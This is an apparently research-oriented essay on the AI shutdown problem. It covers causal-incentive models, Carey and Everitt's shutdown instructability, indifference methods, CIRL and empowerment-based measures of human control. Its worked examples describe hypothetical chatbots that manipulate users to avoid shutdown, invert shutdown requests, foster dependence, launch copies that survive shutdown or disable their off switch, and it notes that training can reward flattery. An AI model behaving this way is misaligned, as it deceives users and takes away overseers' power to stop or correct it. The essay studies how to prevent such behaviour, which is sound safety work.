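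In one of their examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long route. If the person falls into the river by accident, though, the agent takes the short route, which shows that it responds to where the person is without having an incentive to move them.

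Designers want this combination for requests. A path-specific objective can leave an AI with nothing to gain by changing what people ask for, much as indifference methods try to leave it with nothing to gain or lose when someone presses its off switch. Suppose the obedient chatbot maximises T, H is treated as delicate, and M = 0 is the default. The objective then scores either choice of M using the request that the user would have made without manipulation, which is H = L. Conversation time in the score is therefore L whether or not the chatbot manipulates the user, so manipulation no longer raises the score. At the response stage, the chatbot still acts on the request that the user actually makes.

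But the chatbot has no reason to avoid manipulation either, because both choices have the same score. If manipulative messages also took longer to read, and so lengthened conversations by a path that does not involve H, the chatbot would send them, and people's requests would change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues recognise this problem. Their method is safe only if the delicate variables are also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, and they describe it as an empirical matter of degree.

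Their experiment with a simulated recommender system shows the difference. Neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, who were assumed to become more interested in whatever they saw. Compared with ordinary training, the path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones did so faster because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

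The method also requires an estimate of how the delicate variables would have developed under the default. For effects that unfold over more than one step, experiments alone cannot provide this estimate, so the designers have to add assumptions or use a simulation in which they know the functions. One shortcut is to freeze the delicate variables at their current values, as the redesigned recommender does when it keeps rewarding clicks according to the user's original opinions.

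### When people's preferences change

Freezing has a drawback, because people also change their minds for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change over time and an AI that can influence the change. In one example, a system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this exposure at −100 per step, but at +100 once he believes the theories.

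If the system scores each step by Bob's rating at the time, exposing him to the theories raises the total score whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, since the later gains outweigh the first loss. If it scores every step as Bob would initially have rated it, it does not expose him. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them, and if he happens to recover, the best policy is to lead him back to believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more content about the theories.

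An objective based on a person's frozen preferences can lead an AI to change the person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet, and then to remain one while he is miserable. His later preferences aren't part of the objective, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on them, but they change as a side effect of pursuing what he first wanted.

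For this reason, Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of influence. They compare how a person's reward function develops under the AI's policy with how it would have developed if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if the two differ under every optimal policy, whatever path the influence takes. The poet's assistant has such an incentive. The definition is useful for detecting side effects, but it requires a baseline of inaction and counts influence that people welcome, such as teaching.

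Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not reliably solve the problem. It rules out forms of influence that take many steps, and it can make slow ones not worthwhile. But clickbait is optimal for a recommender that plans only one step ahead, and a poor strategy for one that plans further ahead, because users eventually stop trusting the recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under their most cautious proposal, a policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. They also argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, resembles an objective based on people's final preferences, because raters judge each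 response after reading it. Without special precautions, such training can reward a model for flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

Removing the chatbot's incentive to influence shutdown requests therefore does not settle which requests should count. If a user gradually comes to depend on the chatbot and stops asking it to shut down, a designer could give priority to what the user wanted at first or to what the user asks for now. The diagram can show which incentives each choice would give the chatbot, but not which choice is right.

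### Incentive and intention

Incentives are properties of a training set-up. They describe what every optimal policy would do, but a trained system may not have an optimal policy. Q-learning, for instance, did not find the best policy in Langlois and Everitt's experiments. To find out whether a particular chatbot influences its users in order to change what they ask for, we need a concept that applies to one system's actual decisions.

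Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. If he were going to receive the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to collect it. But he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

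The obedient chatbot discussed earlier maximises conversation time and manipulates only the users who would otherwise leave. If such a user were certain to ask it to carry on even without manipulation, the chatbot would do just as well by not manipulating them. It therefore intends the user to make that request. It does not intend the user's loss of utility, because if that loss were guaranteed without manipulation, the user would still ask it to stop, and the chatbot would still do better by manipulating them.

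The full definition allows for agents with several reasons. Someone may give to charity to help others, impress friends and reduce their taxes, even if no single reason would have been enough. Ward and colleagues look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action just as good, and require that no smaller set would do. They also restrict the guarantee to particular background settings, so that an agent does not count as intending outcomes that happened by luck.

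Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the outcome to utility. They differ in whose model and which policy we examine. Intention depends on the agent's beliefs, so we assess it using the agent's own causal model, which may be mistaken. A chatbot that wrongly believes flattery keeps people talking can intend that effect but never achieve it, or achieve it only by other means. Like the incentive criteria, the definition of intention covers a single decision.

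Nobody can read a chatbot's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on how an agent's behaviour would adapt if its environment changed. They apply this version to reinforcement learning agents and language models. The two versions agree if the agent stays optimal when the environment changes and adapts only to gain utility.

For the chatbot, testers could retrain a copy in an environment where every user asks it to carry on, whatever it says. If the original manipulated users only to obtain that request, and manipulation lowers the copy's reward even slightly, the copy should learn to stop. If it continues, either the manipulation serves some other purpose or the copy has failed to adapt, and testers would need further experiments to tell which. Testing the original chatbot with frozen weights would not work, because it could not adapt to the new environment.

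## Adding obedience, vigilance and caution to the definition

An AI with no incentive to manipulate people may still manipulate them as a side effect, or may ignore their requests without manipulating anyone. Carey and Everitt therefore define safe shutdown by the AI's behavior and its consequences, regardless of the AI's incentives or intentions. Their definition, *shutdown instructability*, adds two conditions to obedience, one on the request and one on the state in which a shutdown leaves people.

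The definition applies to a *shutdown problem*, which is any structural causal influence model with one AI, two AI decisions and a path of this form:

first decision → H → second decision → S → U

In the chatbot model, the decisions are M and O. In general, each decision can have any number of options, and the model can include other variables. There is only one request, to shut down or to carry on. For a longer interaction, a modeller can treat each moment as a separate shutdown problem, in which the second decision is the AI's current one and the first covers everything it did before.

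A policy is *beneficial* if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero. Zero is a neutral level that the modeller chooses. This choice doesn't restrict the definition, because adding a constant to a utility function can put zero at any level.

### Three conditions and the gaps they close

Obedience requires that the AI shut down whenever an intervention sets the request to "shut down":

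P_π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Obedience adds the direction that the basic test lacks, so it rules out a chatbot that does the opposite of what users ask. It also covers situations in which nobody would ask the AI to stop. Carey and Everitt define a weaker version, obedience *on distribution*, which requires only that the AI stop whenever people do ask: P_π(H = 0, S ≠ 0) = 0. The L-reading chatbot passes the weaker version, because unmanipulated users ask for what suits them, but fails the full version, because it would not stop for the user who has to leave for work.

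Vigilance concerns the person. Write pa^H for what the human knows when making the request, and U_{S=0} for the utility that would result if the AI were off. The human is vigilant if

E_π[U | pa^H] < E_π[U_{S=0} | pa^H] implies H = 0

A policy ensures vigilance if this holds with probability 1. Manipulate-obey fails because users who would be better off without the chatbot tell it to carry on, and get −1 instead of the 0 they would have got from shutdown. The chatbot that manipulates only users who would otherwise leave fails for the same reason.

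A vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary. Someone who knows nothing about the AI can be vigilant by always asking for it, and better information lets them ask less often. But vigilance does not require the AI to provide that information. Suppose a chatbot benefits two-thirds of its users by 1 point each and harms the rest by 1 point each, and no user can tell which group they are in. Given what they know, each user's expected utility is 1/3, so all of them can let the chatbot run and still be vigilant. If the chatbot told them which group they were in, the users it harms would leave and the average would rise to 2/3. Vigilance rules out hiding information only if the human then fails to ask for shutdown when their evidence favors it.

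Caution closes a different gap. Suppose a chatbot takes over a user's medication reminders and deletes every other copy of the schedule. Its conversation now costs the user 1 point, but losing it would cost 2. A vigilant user has no need to ask for shutdown, since −1 is better than −2. The chatbot has obeyed every request and hidden nothing, and the user is still worse off than if it had never existed. Caution excludes this policy by requiring that

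E_π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

This is an average over all background settings. If the settings stand for different users, a chatbot could count as cautious even though some users depend on it heavily, as long as others would gain enough from its absence.

The three conditions formalize most of what Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015, when they introduced the word *corrigible* for AI systems that accept correction. An obedient AI must keep the off switch working and must not leave other agents running, because S counts any agents the AI has created. But the conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the benefit outweighs the harm, a vigilant human has no reason to stop it. The AI may even manipulate people into being vigilant.

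*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defends something similar. An earlier formulation by Thornley forbids an AI from either preventing or causing the pressing of its shutdown button. The 2026 paper drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it might be good for an AI to encourage one if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Unlike obedience, which has no exceptions, the AI's duties in the paper apply only in specified circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations.

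### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof sorts situations by what the human knows.

Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown in any situation where the policy would do worse than shutdown in expectation. Obedience means that the AI then shuts down, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. In every other situation, the policy does at least as well as shutdown by definition. Averaging over all situations gives E_π[U] ≥ E_π[U_{S=0}], and caution means that the right-hand side is at least 0.

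The argument shows that situations of the first sort cannot occur. The comparison uses the policy's actual behaviour, including its response to the request, and once the AI has stopped, the policy does no worse than shutdown. Vigilance can therefore hold trivially when the AI's behaviour leaves the human nothing to guard against.

The guarantee is only that people are no worse off on average than the neutral level. It doesn't cover how much better off they could have been. It also applies to a particular pair of an AI and a person, so the same chatbot may be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a careless one.

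### An AI that stops at the right times without listening

Waiting for instructions is not the only way to shut down when needed. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if, for every pa^H of positive probability,

E_π[U | pa^H] < E_π[U_{S=0} | pa^H] implies P_π(S = 0 | pa^H) = 1

The definition no longer depends on the request. An AI that has shut down does exactly as well as shutdown, so the definition requires the policy to do at least as well as shutdown in every situation that the human can distinguish. Averaging over these situations, as before, shows that a cautious, shutdown aligned policy is beneficial.

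Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. A shutdown aligned policy can fail to be shutdown instructable, but only because it is not obedient, since it satisfies vigilance trivially and caution is a separate requirement in any case. The table applies the definitions to the seven chatbot policies. All seven are cautious because utility is 0 whenever the chatbot is off.

| Policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned |
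|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate-obey | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manipulate-invert | No | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
| Always shut down | Yes | Yes, trivially | Yes | Yes |
| Never shut down | No | Yes | No | No |
| L-reading | On distribution only | Yes, trivially | Weakly | Yes |
| Coin | No | Yes | No | No |

"Weakly" means that the policy meets the definition when obedience on distribution replaces full obedience. Manipulate-invert fails because it disobeys. Its manipulation does not violate vigilance, since the chatbot still stops for everyone who is better off without it.

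Theorem 10 in Carey and Everitt gives conditions under which an aligned AI has to listen to the human. A shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if the AI does not always shut down, its second decision determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it is uncertain about what the human wants. Uncertainty here means that when the human asks for shutdown, the AI cannot rule out that shutdown is better. If it ignored the request, it would sometimes continue when it should have stopped, and so would not be aligned. This argument does not apply to manipulate-invert, because the chatbot knows that it has reversed the user's request and so infers from a shutdown request that the user values the conversation.

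The uncertainty condition is worth keeping in its verbal form but not in its formal one, which is much stronger. The formal version requires a positive probability that the policy, as it actually behaves, does worse than shutdown. An aligned policy never does worse than shutdown, so it can meet this condition only if nobody ever asks for shutdown.

### When the human changes their mind

Manipulate-invert, L-reading and respect-obey all give users an expected utility of 1/2, but they differ when people change. Turner proposed in 2020 that we want corrigible AI because it would not stand in our way if we wanted something else, and called this property *non-obstruction*. Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

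To test both ideas, Carey and Everitt compare a policy with shutdown. A policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if

E_π[U] ≥ E_π[U_{S=0}]

Soft interventions on U and H can represent a person with new values and the behaviour that follows from them. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if the same policy weakly outperforms shutdown after each one.

An obedient AI cannot protect people who stop paying attention, so the main result covers only changes that *preserve vigilance*. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every background setting where they were vigilant before. By Theorem 14, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance.

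One direction follows from the earlier proof. Obedience still holds after any change in people's habits, because do(H = 0) overrides whatever function H has, and after any change in their values, because U is downstream of S. Vigilance still holds by assumption. The policy therefore still does at least as well as shutdown.

For the other direction, suppose the AI disobeys in one situation out of a million, and a person asks for shutdown in exactly that situation and loses α points whenever the AI ignores a request. If α is large enough, the policy does worse than shutdown on average. A similar construction penalises a policy that lets vigilance lapse. For L-reading, suppose everyone who enjoys the conversation has to leave for work, asks for shutdown, and loses 1 point if the chatbot keeps talking. L-reading then gives an expected utility of −1/2, while respect-obey gives 0.

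Carey and Everitt take the theorem to justify conditions that must hold with probability 1. That conclusion depends on letting α grow without limit. Suppose no situation can leave the human, on average, more than B points worse off than shutdown would, and the policy does worse than shutdown in situations with total probability δ. Then its expected utility is at least E_π[U_{S=0}] − δB. If a chatbot can leave a user at most 1 point worse off, a failure in one conversation in a thousand lowers the guarantee by only 0.001. When a system's failure could be catastrophic, B is enormous, and it is hard to avoid requiring the conditions to hold with probability 1.

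Proposition 15 adds that shutdown alignment does not ensure non-obstruction, even under changes that preserve vigilance. The example is manipulate-invert with a user who now cares only about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt report an expected utility of −1 under the policy and 0 under shutdown. Those values are right if the user gains 1 point when obeyed and loses 1 when not. The chatbot disobeys everyone, which gives −1. If it were off, it would match the request of half the users, which gives 0. (The new utility function that the paper prints, U = H, would give 1/2 in both cases and so would not show any obstruction.)

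An aligned AI can obstruct people in this way because it acts on the values they had when its policy was fixed. An obedient AI acts on their requests, which change as their values change.

### The power to stop and the power to choose

A chatbot that always shuts down is obedient, because it shuts down under do(H = 0). Its users get exactly the utility of shutdown, so vigilance holds trivially, even for a user who asks it to continue. If shutdown is harmless, the chatbot is also cautious. It is then shutdown instructable, even though the human's decision has no effect on what it does.

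A chatbot that is always off is also non-obstructive, because it does exactly as well as shutdown whatever people come to value. The definition of outperforming shutdown therefore needs a weak inequality, which Carey and Everitt use. With a strict inequality, this obedient and trivially vigilant policy would count as obstructive, and Theorem 14 would be false.

So shutdown instructability ensures that people can stop an AI, but not that they can choose whether it runs. Carey and Everitt note that a cautious AI that always shuts down is beneficial, and they exclude indiscriminate shutdown in Theorem 10. They do not exclude it from the definition, which concerns an AI's safety rather than its usefulness. A chatbot also meets all three conditions if it shuts down at random in 99% of conversations and obeys in the rest without manipulating anyone.

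Requiring the mirror image of obedience would restore the choice:

P_π(S = 1 | do(H = 1)) = 1

An AI that meets both requirements does what the human asks in every background setting, so its shutdown always depends on the request. But the extra requirement also prevents an AI from stopping itself when it detects a fault, and rules out a timer that stops a forgotten session. A designer who wants those features has to accept that the AI will sometimes stop when someone has asked it to continue.

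Some designers want an AI that shuts down without a human request. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI shutdown as its goal and placing it inside two nested containers, with the means of shutting itself down outside the inner one. An AI able to break out of the inner container would switch itself off before it became capable of anything worse. The paper gives an informal theorem that, under its assumptions, nobody will ever create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The assumptions are strong. Designers must anticipate every dangerous capability, capabilities must not increase too much at once, the AI must pursue its goal correctly, and people must not press ahead after a shutdown.

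### Indifference to the request

How could training produce a shutdown instructable AI? Carey and Everitt analyse three existing proposals and add one of their own.

*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, pays the AI compensation when someone asks it to shut down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the request. Let R_N be the reward for its normal task and R_S a reward for shutting down, which equals −k if the AI is still running and 0 otherwise. The AI maximises

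E_π[H·R_N + (1 − H)(R_S + f)]

where the compensation f is E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0]. (The algorithm as printed has R_N instead of R_S in the last bracket, but the terms then fail to cancel.) Working out the expectation leaves E[R_N | H = 1]. When the AI makes its first decision, it therefore plans as if nobody will ask it to stop.

For a large enough k, this yields a weakly shutdown instructable policy under four assumptions:

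- Any first decision that is best for the normal task, given that people ask the AI to carry on, also keeps them vigilant.
- After any such decision, the AI is still able to obey.
- Both requests have positive probability under every policy.
- Every policy is cautious.

The second assumption fails for a chatbot that can start a copy of itself that doesn't take requests and helps a little with the task. An AI that plans as if no shutdown request will come has an incentive to start the copy.

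*Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with the copy by scoring the AI under both possible requests:

E_π[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E_π[R_S | do(H = 0)]

This is a path-specific objective, so the AI still gains nothing by changing the request, but the second term now subtracts k points if a copy of the AI survives shutdown. If any obedient policy exists, a large k makes the AI choose one. The AI is then fully obedient, because the interventions also cover requests that people would never make. The objective does not ensure that an optimal policy will keep people vigilant or be cautious, so both remain assumptions.

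Both methods fail in an example in the paper's appendix. The AI gets a bonus γ for manipulating people, by a route that does not involve the shutdown request. Neither method counts the manipulation's effect on the request, so under both the AI manipulates people and then obeys them. According to the text, half of the people who would be better off without the AI then fail to ask for shutdown and lose 4 points each, and expected utility is −1/4.

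The equations in the accompanying figure do not produce this. With ε as a second fair coin, they are

H = L and (M or ε)

U = S(3L − 4)

Under manipulation, H = L, so people with L = 0 always ask for shutdown. Those with L = 1 keep the AI running and lose 1 point each, so expected utility is −1/2. The figure of −1/4 comes from the equations without manipulation. Under causal indifference, the AI does choose to manipulate, but its score is γ + 1 rather than the paper's γ + 1 + β, where β is the weight on the shutdown reward.

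The failure occurs under either reading, since expected utility is lower than under shutdown. In a version that fits the verbal description, H = L or (M and ε), and a running AI gives people 1 point if L = 1 and −4 if L = 0. Manipulating people then yields an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−4) = −½, whereas leaving them alone and obeying them yields ½.

### Learning what people want

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), gives the AI the human's utility as its objective, E_π[U], but does not tell it the values L on which that utility depends. The AI has to learn L from what people do, so it has a reason to heed requests. The same group's off-switch game, published a year later, shows that such an AI will follow a human who gives optimal instructions.

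CIRL aims at shutdown alignment. Carey and Everitt prove that it achieves this if the AI has worked out L, controls whether it shuts down, knows everything else the human knows, and deals with a human who never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. But with L known, these assumptions lead towards L-reading, not obedience. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves, that an AI that can get the human's information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. The paper also conjectures that AI systems will in practice treat their goals as settled, in which case they would lack the uncertainty that makes CIRL defer.

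Even an uncertain AI can go wrong if its assumptions about people are mistaken. In the appendix's second example, a person has one of three equally likely preferences, 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means preferring shutdown, and the AI picks one of three matching actions. Without manipulation, the person reports the preference truthfully. Manipulation shifts the report up by one step in one model of the person and by two steps in another, wrapping round after 2. An AI confident in one model will manipulate the person, collect a bonus for doing so and use that model to decode the report. If the model is wrong, the AI will infer the wrong preference.

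| Policy | Stated expected utility | From the figure's equations | With a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, right model | More than 2/3 | 4/3 | 0.73 |
| Manipulate, wrong model | −2/3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Do not manipulate, obey | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The figure's utility function is U = S(2·[O = L] + M − 1), where the bracket equals 1 if the action matches the preference and 0 otherwise. The bonus M exactly offsets the loss from a wrong action, so the mistaken AI yields the same utility as shutdown. Shrinking the bonus to 0.1 makes the mistake harmful, as the last column shows. However, an AI will then manipulate only if it is more than 95% sure of its model.

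The smaller bonus also means that a person who prefers shutdown fails to ask for it when the AI has the wrong model. The switch between models therefore does not preserve vigilance, although the paper says it does. The example still shows that CIRL with a mistaken prior can harm people who would have been served well by an AI that simply obeyed them. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), reprints both examples with the same equations and numbers.

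### Putting the conditions in as constraints

The fourth algorithm, *constrained optimisation*, imposes the definition directly by maximising any reward R subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If some policy meets these constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable one, and the proof is immediate.

The constraints work even with a bad objective. Let R be conversation time in the chatbot model. Obedience and vigilance together require the chatbot to be off for every user who is better off without it, so conversation time cannot exceed 1/2. Respect-obey reaches that limit, so the best a chatbot that maximizes only conversation time can do is leave people's judgment alone and follow their requests. Always shutting down also satisfies the constraints when shutdown is harmless, but it scores 0, so maximizing R rules it out.

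*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also gives safety priority over the task. It proves that no single reward, added up over time, can make an agent satisfy all five criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues across a broad class of decision problems. It instead ranks separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task reward only after satisfying the safety rewards.

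### The human's utility function

Carey and Everitt themselves raise an objection to constrained optimisation. Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility, so an AI would need to know U to check them. But an AI that knew U could simply maximise it, with little need for instructions. Worse, corrigibility was meant to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong, and an algorithm that needs the right one as an input doesn't provide that protection.

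Carey and Everitt reply that the definition can serve as a target for methods that do not need U. To help people stay vigilant, designers could have AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, train the AI to spell out the plan's consequences, use indifference methods to remove incentives to lie, or detect lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. To promote caution, they could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects, which requires no precise knowledge of what people value. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement. They also note that obedience would keep some value even if U were known, since it prevents the AI from obstructing people when they change.

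The reply turns the algorithm into a research programme. That is a fair use of a definition, but it means that nobody can run the algorithm as written, even though it is the only one of the four that is sound by construction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites the three conditions but directly addresses only obedience, by describing a way to convert a goal into one under which the AI accepts shutdown. It leaves keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless to the original goal, so the original difficulty of specifying what people value remains.

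The definition of obedience does not refer to U, but it still depends on a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple program, but it may be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network, and useless against one that has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that, ideally, a system that shuts down should stop influencing the world and return control to its user responsibly. For the electricity network, S = 0 therefore has to include a safe handover, which the modeller must describe.

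## Measuring how much human decisions matter

A chatbot that misses one shutdown request in ten and one that ignores every request are both disobedient. Choosing between them, or checking whether an update has reduced users' control, requires a measure that comes in degrees.

### The difference between two interventions

The simplest measure is how much the request changes the probability of shutdown:

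Δ = P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) − P(S = 0 | do(H = 1))

Δ equals the probability that the chatbot obeys minus the probability that it inverts, so its sign shows which the chatbot does more often. If a chatbot misses a tenth of shutdown requests and otherwise does as the user asks, Δ is 0.9.

But Δ compares only two choices and tracks only one outcome. If a user has twenty commands and the chatbot can end up in a hundred states, there are 190 pairs of commands to compare, with a hundred differences for each pair. Measures from information theory condense the probabilities of every state under every command into one number.

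### Mutual information and capacity

The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. To measure influence, suppose testers send each request h with probability q(h), whatever the user wants. The mutual information between request and outcome is then

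I = Σ_h q(h) Σ_s P(S = s | do(H = h)) log₂ [P(S = s | do(H = h)) / P_q(S = s)]

where P_q(S = s) is the overall probability of s under the testers' mix of requests.

The probabilities have to come from interventions, because mutual information computed from the L-reading chatbot's logs would be a full bit even though the requests have no effect.

The *channel capacity* from H to S is the highest mutual information that any choice of q can produce. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the capacity from an agent's actions to later states as a general measure of control, and called it *empowerment*. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero if the actions don't affect later states, and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states. For example, if the chatbot that aims for three conversations a day can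 open up to k windows, the user can bring about 4 − k different totals, so the user's empowerment falls from 2 bits at k = 0 to zero at k = 3.

Suppose the testers send the obedient chatbot each request half the time. Each outcome then has an overall probability of 1/2, and a probability of 1 after the request that produces it. The logarithm is log₂ 2 = 1 for both outcomes, so the mutual information is one bit. This is the chatbot's capacity, because S has only two values and no q can give more than one bit. The inverting chatbot swaps the two outcomes, which doesn't change the calculation, so its capacity is also one bit. For the L-reading chatbot, both outcomes have probability 1/2 after either request, so the logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the capacity is zero.

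Capacity is zero exactly when every human request yields the same outcome distribution. The inner sum in the formula is the relative entropy between the outcome distribution for one request and the average distribution, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If all requests share one distribution, that distribution is also the average, so the mutual information is zero for every q. If two requests have different distributions, the testers can send each of them half the time, and the mutual information is positive because the average differs from both.

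So a person has positive capacity exactly when the system passes the distributional version of the basic test. Capacity is zero for the chatbot that obeys or inverts the user's choice depending on a coin toss the user can't see, but rises to one bit if the screen shows the result before the user chooses.

An agent with only one available action has no capacity at any horizon, however much the world around it changes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) confirms this in an exact model at one, two and three steps, as a check against confusing motion with control. Users likewise have no capacity when a chatbot removes the "shut down" button and leaves them only one message to send.

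### Whose choices to assume

Mutual information depends on q, the distribution over human decisions. Suppose the users of an obedient chatbot ask for shutdown in one conversation out of a hundred. If q matches those frequencies, the mutual information is 0.08 bits. It would be 1 bit if users asked for shutdown in half of conversations, even though the off switch works equally well in both cases.

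Capacity avoids this by taking whichever q gives the highest value. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that this q is a device for scoring a situation, not a model of what the person will do. Capacity therefore counts choices people might never make. The chatbot that manipulates only the users who would otherwise leave still has a capacity of one bit, because it would obey a shutdown request if it received one. If q reflects how its users actually behave, the mutual information is zero, since they all ask it to carry on.

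Low mutual information under actual behaviour is therefore a useful warning sign of manipulation, but an ambiguous one, since mutual information is also zero for an honest chatbot that nobody wants to stop. An auditor who sees a low value still has to find out why the requests are so one-sided.

Another choice is whether to use the true effects of a person's actions or the effects the person expects. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, compute capacity from an agent's actions to the observations it anticipates. By this measure, a user who trusts a broken off switch has one bit of capacity. Expected effects are useful for explaining what people do, but a safety claim must be based on the true effects.

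### How far ahead to look

The measured capacity can be lower over a longer horizon. If a timer turns an obedient chatbot off at midnight, the user's request has a capacity of one bit over whether the chatbot is running at 11 p.m., but zero over whether it is running the next morning.

A longer horizon can also raise the figure. If a user can turn the chatbot on or off every hour for eight hours, the capacity is 8 bits when the outcome is the whole sequence, but 1 bit when it is only the final state. Klyubin and colleagues used the final state, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole sequence. A figure in bits therefore means little unless the horizon and outcome are stated. Short horizons are more dangerous when a chatbot slowly makes people dependent on it, because the measure can miss the growing dependence while each user can still stop the chatbot tonight.

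### Influence over things nobody wants

Suppose a chatbot lets users choose among eight colour themes but not switch it off. The capacity from their commands to the chatbot's state is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A chatbot with a single theme and a working off switch has a capacity of 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can mislead an assistant whose objective is to maximise a person's empowerment. In their example, the person may hold any of four goals, and the assistant chooses between two arrangements. In the first, the person cannot attain any goal but can flip seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight options per step and a capacity of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. In the second, the switches do nothing, but the person can attain whichever goal they hold, at any one of the three steps or not at all. That gives 4 ×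 3 + 1 = 13 histories and a capacity of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. The assistant picks the first arrangement, and adding more useless switches widens the gap without limit.

One remedy is to count only part of the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment relative to a "sensor", which selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. A sensor that registers only whether the chatbot is running would give the colour themes no weight. But whoever picks the sensor decides which outcomes matter, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

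Another remedy is to account for what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define *goal revelation* as the mutual information between a person's goal and the events that follow. They prove that it never exceeds empowerment, and that it must reach a certain minimum for a person to be able to attain their goals. This measure excludes the useless switches, because they reveal nothing about the goal a person is pursuing. It does not fix the problem of direction. In a case with two possible goals, goal revelation is 0.9 bits both for an interface that gives people what they want 90% of the time and for a rewired version that delivers the other goal 90% of the time.

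These measures can also disagree without such contrived cases. The same paper simulates 1,000 environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome is a possible goal and nothing is rewired. Empowerment and goal revelation tended to rise and fall together, but the same state scored highest on both in only 57.8% of the environments.

The paper also proposes a way to monitor deployed systems. Let P be the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and K the average number of goals, out of N, that an interaction satisfies by any means. Goal revelation is then at least

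P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

An auditor can estimate P and K from logs if the logs record each person's goal. For a chatbot whose users want it either on or off, N = 2 and K = 1. The bound is one bit both when users always get what they want (P = 1) and when they never do (P = 0), so the auditor also has to check whether P is above or below K/N.

But if users' goals match L, the L-reading chatbot also scores P = 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the AI has no access to people's goals, so a goal can affect events only through what the person does. The chatbot breaks this assumption by reading L, and its users have full goal revelation but no empowerment. So when an AI may be predicting what people want, the monitor is no substitute for an experiment in which requests are chosen at random.

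### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power directly by success. Let V(s, g) be the probability that goal g comes about, starting from situation s, if the person pursues it. The person's power is

W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ

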